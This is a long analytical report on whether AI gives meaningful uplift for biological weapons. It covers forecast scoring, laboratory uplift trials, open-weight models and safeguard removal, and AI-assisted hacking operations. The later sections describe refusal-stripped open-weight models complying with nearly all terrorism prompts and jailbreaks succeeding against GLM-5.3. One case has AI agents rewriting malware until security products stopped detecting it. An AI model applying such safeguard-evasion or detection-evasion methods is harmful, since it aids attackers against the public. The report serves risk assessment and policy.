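A sceptic can reply that the danger always seems to be a couple of years away. In 2019 the predicted danger was a flood of fake text, and in 2023 it was biological weapons in two or three years. In January 2026 Amodei thought that models were "probably" approaching the dangerous point, and that September the message was that there was still time to prepare. The feared user has also changed, from a novice with a chatbot to a scientist with agents and design tools. If both the date and the danger can change whenever nothing happens, no outcome could show that the forecast was wrong.

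The charge that the same prediction has failed repeatedly is partly unfair, because it treats separate claims by different people as one forecast. Nobody at OpenAI said that GPT-2 would help terrorists make weapons. The evidence has also changed, since RAND's teams got no measurable help from chatbots in 2023, but by 2025 models were outperforming virologists on a difficult test. Someone who repeatedly warns that dangerous capabilities are getting closer, and can show that they are, has not repeated a failed prediction.

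The complaint applies more strongly to Amodei, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, gave the Senate his timeframe in 2023 and returned to the subject in 2026. He did not attach a probability to a dated event on any of these occasions. Doing so would have let others check his accuracy.

Forecasts that include probabilities can be tested even if the forecaster keeps moving the deadline. Suppose someone announces every January that there is a 50% chance of a dangerous capability arriving that year. If it fails to arrive five years in a row, the forecaster has been either badly mistaken or very unlucky, because accurate forecasts would produce such a run only about 3% of the time. If the forecaster had said 10% each year, five misses in a row would be unremarkable, with a probability of 59%, so readers can't judge the record without knowing the stated probabilities.

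### Scoring Amodei's window

Amodei gave July 2025 to July 2026 as the period in which models could fill in all the missing pieces of a biological attack if nobody built adequate guardrails. Researchers can test this claim despite its condition about guardrails. They can switch off a model's safeguards, as Anthropic did in its planning trials, and see what the model can do.

He was right that models would quickly gain specialist knowledge. By April 2025, 21 months after the testimony and before the window opened, o3 had matched top virologists at troubleshooting. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's participants had expected this to take years longer.

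It is less clear that models could fill in "all" the pieces. Halfway through the window, Amodei himself wrote only that they were probably approaching the point where they could guide a science graduate through the whole process. Two months after it closed, his company could not rule out that its models would help skilled users, but it did not say that they would. The Active Site trial counts against him as far as novices are concerned, though it tested models from the very start of the window. The full claim is therefore unproven. It isn't refuted either, since he spoke of a substantial risk and not a certainty. (Much of this evidence comes from the company he runs, so his successes deserve a little more suspicion than his failures.)

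The absence of an attack should barely affect the score. He gave no date for one, and if the capability had arrived in July 2025 and a weapon took a year to make, even someone who started immediately could not have attacked before July 2026, when the window closed.

### How to tell a postponed forecast from a failed one

For a forecast of this kind to be testable, the forecaster must specify three things in advance. The first is the capability, defined by a test that a model can pass or fail, with a stated kind of user and the safeguards switched off. "Helps a science graduate complete this set of laboratory tasks" is specific enough, but "becomes dangerous" is too vague. The second is the date by which a model will pass, with a probability. The third is how long attackers will need to adopt the technology and prepare.

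If no model passes by the forecast date, the capability forecast has missed, even if a model passes a year later. Any attack forecast that depended on it is still untested, so it is reasonable to postpone the attack forecast. But the miss should stay on the forecaster's record, and the new date should count as a new forecast. If a model passes on time, the attack forecast stays open until the time allowed for attacks to follow runs out. Years without the predicted attacks after that count against the forecast, and they count more heavily the higher the probability the forecaster gave.

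The allowance makes a large difference. The dates below assume that preparing an attack takes one year. The shorter adoption lag is similar to Boko Haram's with chatbots, and the longer one to Islamic State's with drones.

| When the capability may have arrived | Allowance ends after a one-year lag | Allowance ends after a four-year lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025, when o3 matched top virologists | Spring 2027 | Spring 2030 |
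| September 2026, when Anthropic could no longer reassure people about skilled users | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2031 |

From these dates on, a forecaster can no longer explain the absence of attacks by slow adoption or a lack of preparation time. An attack need not have happened by then, because the annual risk may still be low. Attackers could act sooner, so the absence of attacks before then is still evidence, though weak, against anyone who predicted a high risk.

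Either lag is defensible today because both have precedents. But a forecaster who chooses the one-year lag now and switches to four years in 2027 only because nothing has happened will have moved the deadline, which is what the sceptics complain about.

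## Whether AI can replace laboratory skill: the controlled trials

If the early warnings were wrong only about timing, a good enough chatbot should eventually be able to guide a beginner through laboratory work, but if they overlooked a barrier that advice can't remove, beginners should keep failing however good the models become. Researchers can test this by letting some beginners use AI, restricting others to the internet, and comparing their success in the laboratory. In the only large trial of this kind, AI gave beginners no clear advantage. But researchers who later reread the participants' conversations with the models blamed wrong advice for part of that result, so the trial doesn't settle what newer models could do.

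### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. They worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the result.

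Participants attempted five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The cell, DNA and virus tasks were the core ones, and together they model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They got a goal, a stocked laboratory and an inventory that included useless materials, and they could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

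Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). The success rates for single tasks come from Active Site's own summary.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
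| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close (P = 0.059). People with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap widened to 80% against 63% and became significant. That comparison is less reliable, because the people who kept coming may have differed between the groups.

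Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might instead have cut the success rate by about a quarter. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

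Amodei suggested that mid-2025 models might double or triple the chance of success. The estimate's interval includes a doubling but not a tripling. The comparison is loose because he was writing about the relevant areas of weapons work in general, not about beginners in a laboratory.

### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so a little luck could have changed the result. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large benefit from AI, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

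Even so, the result surprised most forecasters. Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict it, and the median answers were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. There were only 17 of them, but their error fits the theory of tacit knowledge, since experts often don't notice how much of their own skill a beginner lacks.

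More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells without AI, although researchers had expected beginners to struggle because scientists usually learn this skill from a mentor. Five people also completed the whole core sequence without a teacher or AI, in about 156 hours of laboratory time. The practical barrier is therefore high for most beginners but not absolute, and it varies a lot from task to task.

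A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the tasks separately, so nobody had to produce a finished virus from DNA they had made themselves.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Some evidence suggests that the beginners lacked skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

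A reanalysis published in November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, points to the advice itself. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and others at SecureBio and RAND went through the AI group's laboratory notebooks and conversations. They concentrated on the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and way to join them before doing anything by hand. A good model should be able to help with that choice.

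Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the AI group had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original count had made the handwork look like the main obstacle because it put the success rate at 21%, or 12 of the 56 people who had requested the correct pieces. Many of those 56 had also requested wrong pieces and used those instead.

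If all 60 people who requested materials had got a correct plan and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the DNA task, twice the actual share. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan may also have been more careful workers. Since only 18% of the group produced the virus, better advice about DNA alone could not have raised completion of the core sequence above 18%.

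Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions much better than the older models did. This supports the "not yet" explanation, but no one has yet shown that the newer models' better answers help more beginners succeed. SecureBio also built the best-known test of AI's virology skills, so it has some stake in showing that such skills matter in the laboratory.

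### Why a high test score did not carry over

That test is the Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 matched top virologists in April 2025. Experts wrote its questions, which cover problems in practical laboratory work and sometimes include images. In the version that researchers usually report, each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it picks out all the true ones. Virologists with internet access scored about 22%. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 outscored 94% of them on questions in their own specialities.

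The expert who writes a test question has already noticed the problem, described it in the right terms and left out irrelevant details. A beginner looking at a dish of dying cells has to do all of that before a model can help, and may not recognise a wrong answer afterwards. Participants in the trial's AI group could upload images to show the models what they were looking at, but 40% never did.

Newer tests are designed to resemble ordinary laboratory work more closely. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that use raw results, because images chosen for scientific papers may not show how ambiguous real experiments look. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about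 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could often supply such a hint, but a beginner usually couldn't.

The gap between written and practical work is clearest in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which used many of the same models as Active Site. The researchers gave beginners difficult biology problems to solve on paper or by computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They reported that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than three times, so people with AI still got most answers wrong.

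On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which was higher than the experts' score. Beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible, but the models alone often did better still. AI did not improve scores in one long virology exercise in which everyone received the key scientific paper, where people scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of AI's value in such work comes from finding the right source.

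The study was small, with ten people with no scientific background doing the written tests, alternating between AI and the internet, and 47 people with technical backgrounds doing the programming tasks, usually one each. It still found a far larger benefit than Active Site did. The two results are compatible, because a beginner can copy a good answer on a written test but has to carry out the work in a laboratory.

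### The Los Alamos pilot

The other public trial in a working laboratory had only ten participants. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no experience of laboratory biology. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. They had three days to put a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to make a harmless protein.

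On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished. Chemical analysis then confirmed the protein in three samples from the AI group and two from the other group. With only five people in each group, a difference of one is almost no evidence about whether AI helped.

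Experts also gave hints to anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap, and the task was easy enough that most people could finish it without AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues treat the numbers as consistent with uplift but give more weight to their observations of the volunteers. In early runs using a version of ChatGPT with vision and speech, the model's instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. ChatGPT o1 seemed to avoid that mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

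### Trials with biologists

Beginners may be the wrong people to study, because an experienced biologist can already do the handwork, ask precise questions and spot some of a model's mistakes. AI might therefore make a biologist dangerous well before it makes a novice dangerous. By mid-2026, however, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial comparing experienced scientists with and without AI. METR's article, by one of the Active Site trial's co-authors, gives part of the reason: experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define than success at a known procedure, and the work needs closer oversight.

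The available trials of experts cover only planning, and most come from Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, lists a planning trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

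Anthropic's later trials used people with more training. The company describes these trials in the April 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.) Biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

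| Who wrote the protocols | Number of protocols | Average critical errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (2025 trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six with only the internet. But nobody produced a protocol that would have worked. The best one had two critical errors, and Anthropic had said it would consider the result notable if the average fell below 1.8 critical errors. The averages also didn't improve steadily with newer models. The Opus 4.6 group did no better than the group with the older Opus 4.5, although the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Anthropic adds that someone with a perfect protocol would still be far from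 carrying it out, because the procedure is hard even for experts.

In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model. They noticed that the model's answers would develop a user's unworkable idea in detail with no warning that it wouldn't work. This is a serious weakness that a beginner would be especially unlikely to catch.

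Specialists who questioned the same model directly thought it would save an expert meaningful time, but only two of the biologists among them compared it to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Several said it was most helpful on the subjects the user knew least about. One of them warned that this might be an illusion, because people have trouble noticing errors outside their own field.

Two months later, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, urged the company to run larger trials with people and to commission independent ones, which is good advice given that the groups had only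 10 or 12 people.

### Which people matter, and which models

Studying experts matters most if the worry is states or trained insiders. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also points to scientists from neighbouring fields, who could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The Active Site trial offers a little evidence on this, because prior biology experience did not noticeably change how much AI helped people grow cells. But nearly all the participants were novices, so the trial could hardly have detected any advantage a trained scientist might have.

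Studying novices makes sense because the 2023 warnings were about them. If AI helps only scientists, those warnings were wrong about who poses the danger, even if the danger is real. There would also be far fewer potential attackers, because few scientists seem to want to attack anyone.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026), by Jia, Bostock, Mak and their SecureBio colleagues, argues that inexperience is a weak defence even against novices, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The success of so many beginners at growing cells supports this claim. The low completion rate for the core sequence doesn't support it, although making a virus from scratch may not be the simplest route the paper means.

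The models in the trial are now out of date. Participants mostly relied on o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and other models from that period, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Claude Mythos Preview has since scored 57% on the Virology Capabilities Test, up from 48% for Opus 4.6. Active Site's result is good evidence about why beginners with chatbots caused no catastrophe in 2025, but it can't show that they would still fail with the models of December 2026.

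Some handwork may also become unnecessary. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. People ran the instructions and showed the model any error messages, and the robot then succeeded in all three attempts. The job was routine and few people working alone own such a robot, but more than 80% of the trial's participants had failed at joining DNA.

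### What a repeat would show

Active Site says it will repeat the trial, but by December 2026 it had not published results with newer models. A METR author wants a new trial every six months, which seems affordable because the original cost $1.9 million.

The outcome would favour different explanations depending on who succeeded and whether the models had given good advice.

| Result with current models | Explanation it would favour |
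| --- | --- |
| Beginners with AI do several times better than those without | The 2025 models were not yet good enough |
| Both groups do badly, although the AI group followed correct advice | Practical barriers lie beyond advice |
| Both groups do badly, and the models' advice was still wrong | Neither, because the trial would not have tested good advice |
| Experienced scientists gain a lot but beginners don't | Practical barriers for novices, and "not yet" for scientists |

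Success rates alone can't separate the two cases in which both groups do badly, so researchers would also have to check the advice, as Rodriguez and colleagues did. Adding a third group that follows flawless written instructions from an expert would help even more. If that group also failed, there would be little reason to expect better chatbots to help through text alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing the work into parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, which would show where advice stops helping.

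A repeat of the same size, with about 76 people per group, would easily miss a modest improvement. After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeded again, researchers would need roughly 650 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 11%. Another statistically insignificant result from a trial of the original size would therefore be very weak evidence against the "not yet" explanation, unless its supporters had predicted a large effect.

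A jump to 25% with AI, against 5% without it, would be hard to miss even in a trial of the original size, and would be strong evidence that better models can remove much of the practical barrier. But when Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine that result, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought that most of the obstacles to such an outbreak lie outside the tasks in the trial.

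## Open-weight models as a test of the safeguards explanation

If company safeguards have prevented a catastrophe, attacks should become more likely once equally capable models circulate without those safeguards. If the explanation is instead practical barriers, a shortage of willing attackers, or models that are still too weak, the spread of unprotected models should change little. Open-weight models allow this comparison because anyone can download one and remove much of its protection. Nobody has publicly traced a catastrophe to such a model, but so far this counts only slightly against the safeguards explanation, because open-weight models capable enough for a fair test have probably existed for less than a year.

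A would-be attacker can use both open-weight and closed models, so the users of each can't be compared as two separate groups. Once an open-weight model can give him the help he needs, it matters much less whether ChatGPT or Claude would refuse. The useful comparison is therefore between the years before such a model existed and the years after.

### How many months open-weight models trail

An attacker needs only a model good enough for his plan. Once a closed model reaches that level, the gap between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long it will be before people can get the same ability without safeguards.

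The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. On this index, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months in early 2026. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* cautions that this figure uses a generous definition of catching up. *How far behind are open models?* found a larger gap on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, than on public ones. The larger figure may be closer to the truth, because developers can train their models for public tests.

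Three other measurements cover narrower skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. The other two cover hacking and appear in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

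| What the tests cover | Source | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General ability | Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking | UK AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
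| Hacking | Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

No one appears to have published a measurement of how far closed models lead open-weight ones in biology, the field that matters most here. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the lead at around four months, but doesn't say that this figure comes from biology tests. SecureBio also publishes an index of models' ability in biology, built with Epoch AI's method, that could provide a proper estimate.

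For now, the gap in biology can only be estimated indirectly. OpenAI's o3 matched top virologists at troubleshooting in April 2025. That August, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, even that version did worse than o3. But Alibaba had already released an open-weight model in July 2025 that Epoch AI's index ranks above gpt-oss.

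On the same index, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148.2 and o3 scored 147.3, a difference well within the margin of error. This suggests that open-weight models reached o3's level of general ability within about nine months of its release, though general ability isn't the same as skill in virology.

Moonshot published the weights of a much stronger model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that in Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 was generally ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Claude Fable 5. That ranking would be worrying if it held in biology, because GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who took the Virology Capabilities Test when SecureBio assessed the model in April. Anthropic also could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, an older model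 than Opus 4.8, could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

Moonshot's benchmarks may overstate K3's abilities, however. A joint British and American government evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated hacking attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The evaluation focused on hacking, so it doesn't show how good K3 is at biology.

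The gap in biology could also shrink because the leading models are improving more slowly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability.

### How much protection survives release

Many open-weight models refuse few dangerous requests, even before anyone alters the models. SecureBio's BioTIER test includes 398 questions about dangerous biology that a model should not answer for the general public. The most cautious of the 52 models tested refused almost all of these questions, but none of the open-weight models refused as many as half.

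The clearest figures on altered models concern terrorism more broadly. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), from the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, tested 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts drawn from real terrorist uses of AI. The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

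Two of the 27 were open-weight models altered to remove their refusals. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with 100%. Including them lowers the overall refusal rate. The other 25 models refused about 61% of requests, assuming every model received the same number of prompts.

Tech Against Terrorism concluded from a benchmark of 27 models that "open versus closed was not the dividing line", because Falcon3, an open-weight model, ranked among the safest alongside Claude. That may be true of models as their developers release them, although only four of the 27 were closed, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, a fuller account of the benchmark. It is no longer true once users alter the open models, which a serious attacker has every reason to do. A cautious open-weight model therefore protects the public only from people who leave it unaltered.

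These rates measure willingness to help, not ability. Removing a model's refusals can make it less capable, and a model that answers everything may answer badly. The benchmark also covered much more than mass-casualty weapons, so its results don't show what share of dangerous biology questions a model would answer. Tech Against Terrorism considers its figures a minimum because it asked each question once, in English, with no follow-up. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the very largest new models lose their refusals as completely as the two in the test.

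### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but does not remove the underlying knowledge. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This protection is more likely to survive the release of the weights, because anyone who wanted to restore the knowledge would have to find the material and train the model on it.

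In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the best-known experiment on language models, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with and without material relevant to biological threats. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, so filtering is weaker protection against a person who already has the right documents. The models also had only 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many, and a model that size might infer some of what its developer had left out.

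Some developers of open-weight models that design proteins and other biological molecules filter their training data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that language models can now help people undo this filtering, so defeating the safeguard may no longer require an expert.

Choosing what to filter is also hard, because developers can't verify who is using a released model. SecureBio designed BioTIER partly to guide decisions about training data. It sorts 398 dangerous questions into 249 that a model should refuse for everyone and 149 that verified researchers should be able to ask. Filtering suits the first group, but filtering for the second would take useful knowledge away from vaccine researchers as well as attackers.

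If developers filtered all capable open-weight models, the absence of attacks would no longer show what happens without safeguards. That is some way off, because a single developer of a capable model could prevent it by declining to filter, and the unfiltered models already in circulation can't be recalled.

### Why the absence of an attack shows so little

Apart from the short time that capable open-weight models have existed, four other things weaken the comparison.

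Running a large model takes equipment and some skill. An individual can't run Kimi K3 at home, but *Guardrails Under Test* rightly calls this a logistical barrier, since someone with enough computers could run it for others. The barrier also shrinks over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware were a year or less behind the best models. If that pattern held, a model about as good as o3 would have fit on a home computer by roughly April 2026.

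Violent groups may also be slow to switch to open-weight models. The Boko Haram fighters whom Juelich interviewed mostly got what they wanted from mainstream chatbots, so they had little reason to set up their own model. This complicates the comparison, because if closed models already give attackers a good deal of help, removing the remaining safeguards may not change much. It would probably change the most in biology, where the most cautious closed models refuse nearly all dangerous questions.

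*Guardrails Under Test* predicts that terrorists will eventually switch to altered open-weight models. It accepts that they prefer cheap, simple and adaptable tools, and argues that these models are all three and also appeal because no company monitors their use. This convincingly explains why a group might want such a model for planning a bombing, but the model doesn't make a biological weapon any cheaper or simpler.

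Other protections apply whichever model an attacker uses. The Belfer Center lists laboratories, trained staff, specialised equipment and DNA suppliers among the remaining barriers to misuse. If DNA screening prevented a catastrophe by stopping someone who had learned everything from an altered model, the comparison would show only that the AI company's own safeguards were unnecessary while DNA screening was in place, not that all safeguards were.

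The last problem is that misuse of open-weight models is hard to detect. Someone who runs a model on his own computer leaves no account for a company to ban and no conversation for it to report. Tech Against Terrorism has counted more than 30 public cases in which AI helped with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. Such a count will tend to miss people who used a model offline, unless the police seized and searched their computers. Failed and abandoned attempts are also easy to miss, as is an open-weight model's role in an attack.

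These problems make the comparison less informative, but none is evidence that safeguards prevented a catastrophe. Similarly, the prevention paradox doesn't prove that a forecaster's warning was right.

### When the comparison becomes fair

Suppose that company safeguards had been preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have had a 30% chance of occurring each year, and that open-weight models removed this protection in late January 2026. The chance of no catastrophe in the ten months since would be 74%. If the annual risk had instead stayed at 0.3%, the chance would be more than 99%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so a person who began evenly split between these two views should now favour the lower risk by 57 to 43.

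Even that ratio overstates how much the comparison shows. If an attack takes a year to prepare, nobody who began with one of these models could have finished, and the ratio falls to one. For a more modest version of the safeguards explanation, the ratio is close to one regardless of preparation time. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures put the risk of a catastrophe at 1.25% a year without strong safeguards and 0.4% with them, so ten months without one gives a ratio of about 1.01.

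A fair test has to give attackers time to adopt the models and prepare. The dates below include one year for preparation and use the same two adoption lags as before, one like Boko Haram's with chatbots and one like Islamic State's with drones.

| Open-weight models reach | Fair test begins after a one-year lag | Fair test begins after a four-year lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The general level of o3, about January 2026 | Early 2028 | Early 2031 |
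| The level of Kimi K3, July 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2031 |
| The level of the best closed models of September 2026, probably in the first half of 2027 | First half of 2029 | First half of 2032 |

The last row assumes that the gap in biology is four to ten months, the range of the measurements above excluding Epoch AI's older figure of about three months. The first row applies if o3 was good enough to help a novice, but the Active Site trial gives some reason to doubt that it was.

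The test could therefore reasonably start in early 2028 at the earliest. Three more years without a catastrophe would then count against the 30% version by a factor of nearly three. Shifting the odds that far between the experts' two figures would take about 128 years, so counting catastrophes will never settle whether safeguards provide the moderate protection that most specialists have in mind. A single well-documented attack could be more informative. The safeguards explanation would look much stronger if investigators found that closed chatbots had refused the attacker and that an open-weight model had then given him essential help.

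The comparison has already begun in hacking. The Chinese company Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own, an ability Anthropic had announced in a closed model about five months earlier. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that attempts to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards succeeded in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attempts failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but the US government's testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

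A wave of critical software vulnerabilities came to light that October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Closed models can find such flaws too, so the timing alone doesn't show that open-weight models were responsible. But hackers need no laboratory and can retry within minutes, so any effect of removing safeguards should appear in hacking years before it could appear in biology.

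## Why AI misuse grew in hacking but not in mass-casualty weapons

Hackers have used AI to steal data from hundreds of organisations, but nobody is known to have used it to kill people on a large scale. AI companies had safeguards against both kinds of misuse, so the existence of safeguards can't explain the difference. Hacking attracts far more people than mass murder does, and it needs no laboratory. Conventional weapons fall in between, because many groups want them but someone still has to build and test them.

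### Two hacking operations

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes the case of a group whose targets and methods fit Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones.

The group used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Defenders normally slow spies down by learning to recognise their malware, which forces the spies to write more. The biggest change was that this group designed AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rewrite it until they no longer did. People mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. The group stole emails from at least eight organisations, the software kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government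 agency.

The other case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victims pay. Such criminals were searching the internet for badly protected systems long before chatbots existed. AI lets them steal from systems they don't understand, because they can give an agent a general goal and leave the details to it. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Others stole more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

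Both groups used familiar kinds of attack but carried them out faster and with fewer people. The harm Anthropic describes is theft and extortion, not injury. Greater AI autonomy didn't always mean greater harm, since a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's report.

Anthropic warns that its published cases are not typical misuse, but other companies have seen similar operations. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike discovered a campaign in which hackers linked to China used an AI-powered tool to target more than 200 organisations in 14 countries in 11 days.

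It is less clear that AI has made hacking more common overall. *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026) gives figures from Orange Cyberdefense, a company that tracks cases in which hackers steal data for sale or ransom. Orange counted about 1,500 cases in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, an average increase of 36% a year. It counted 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, the full-year total would be 10,000, an increase of 41%, which is only slightly above the earlier average.

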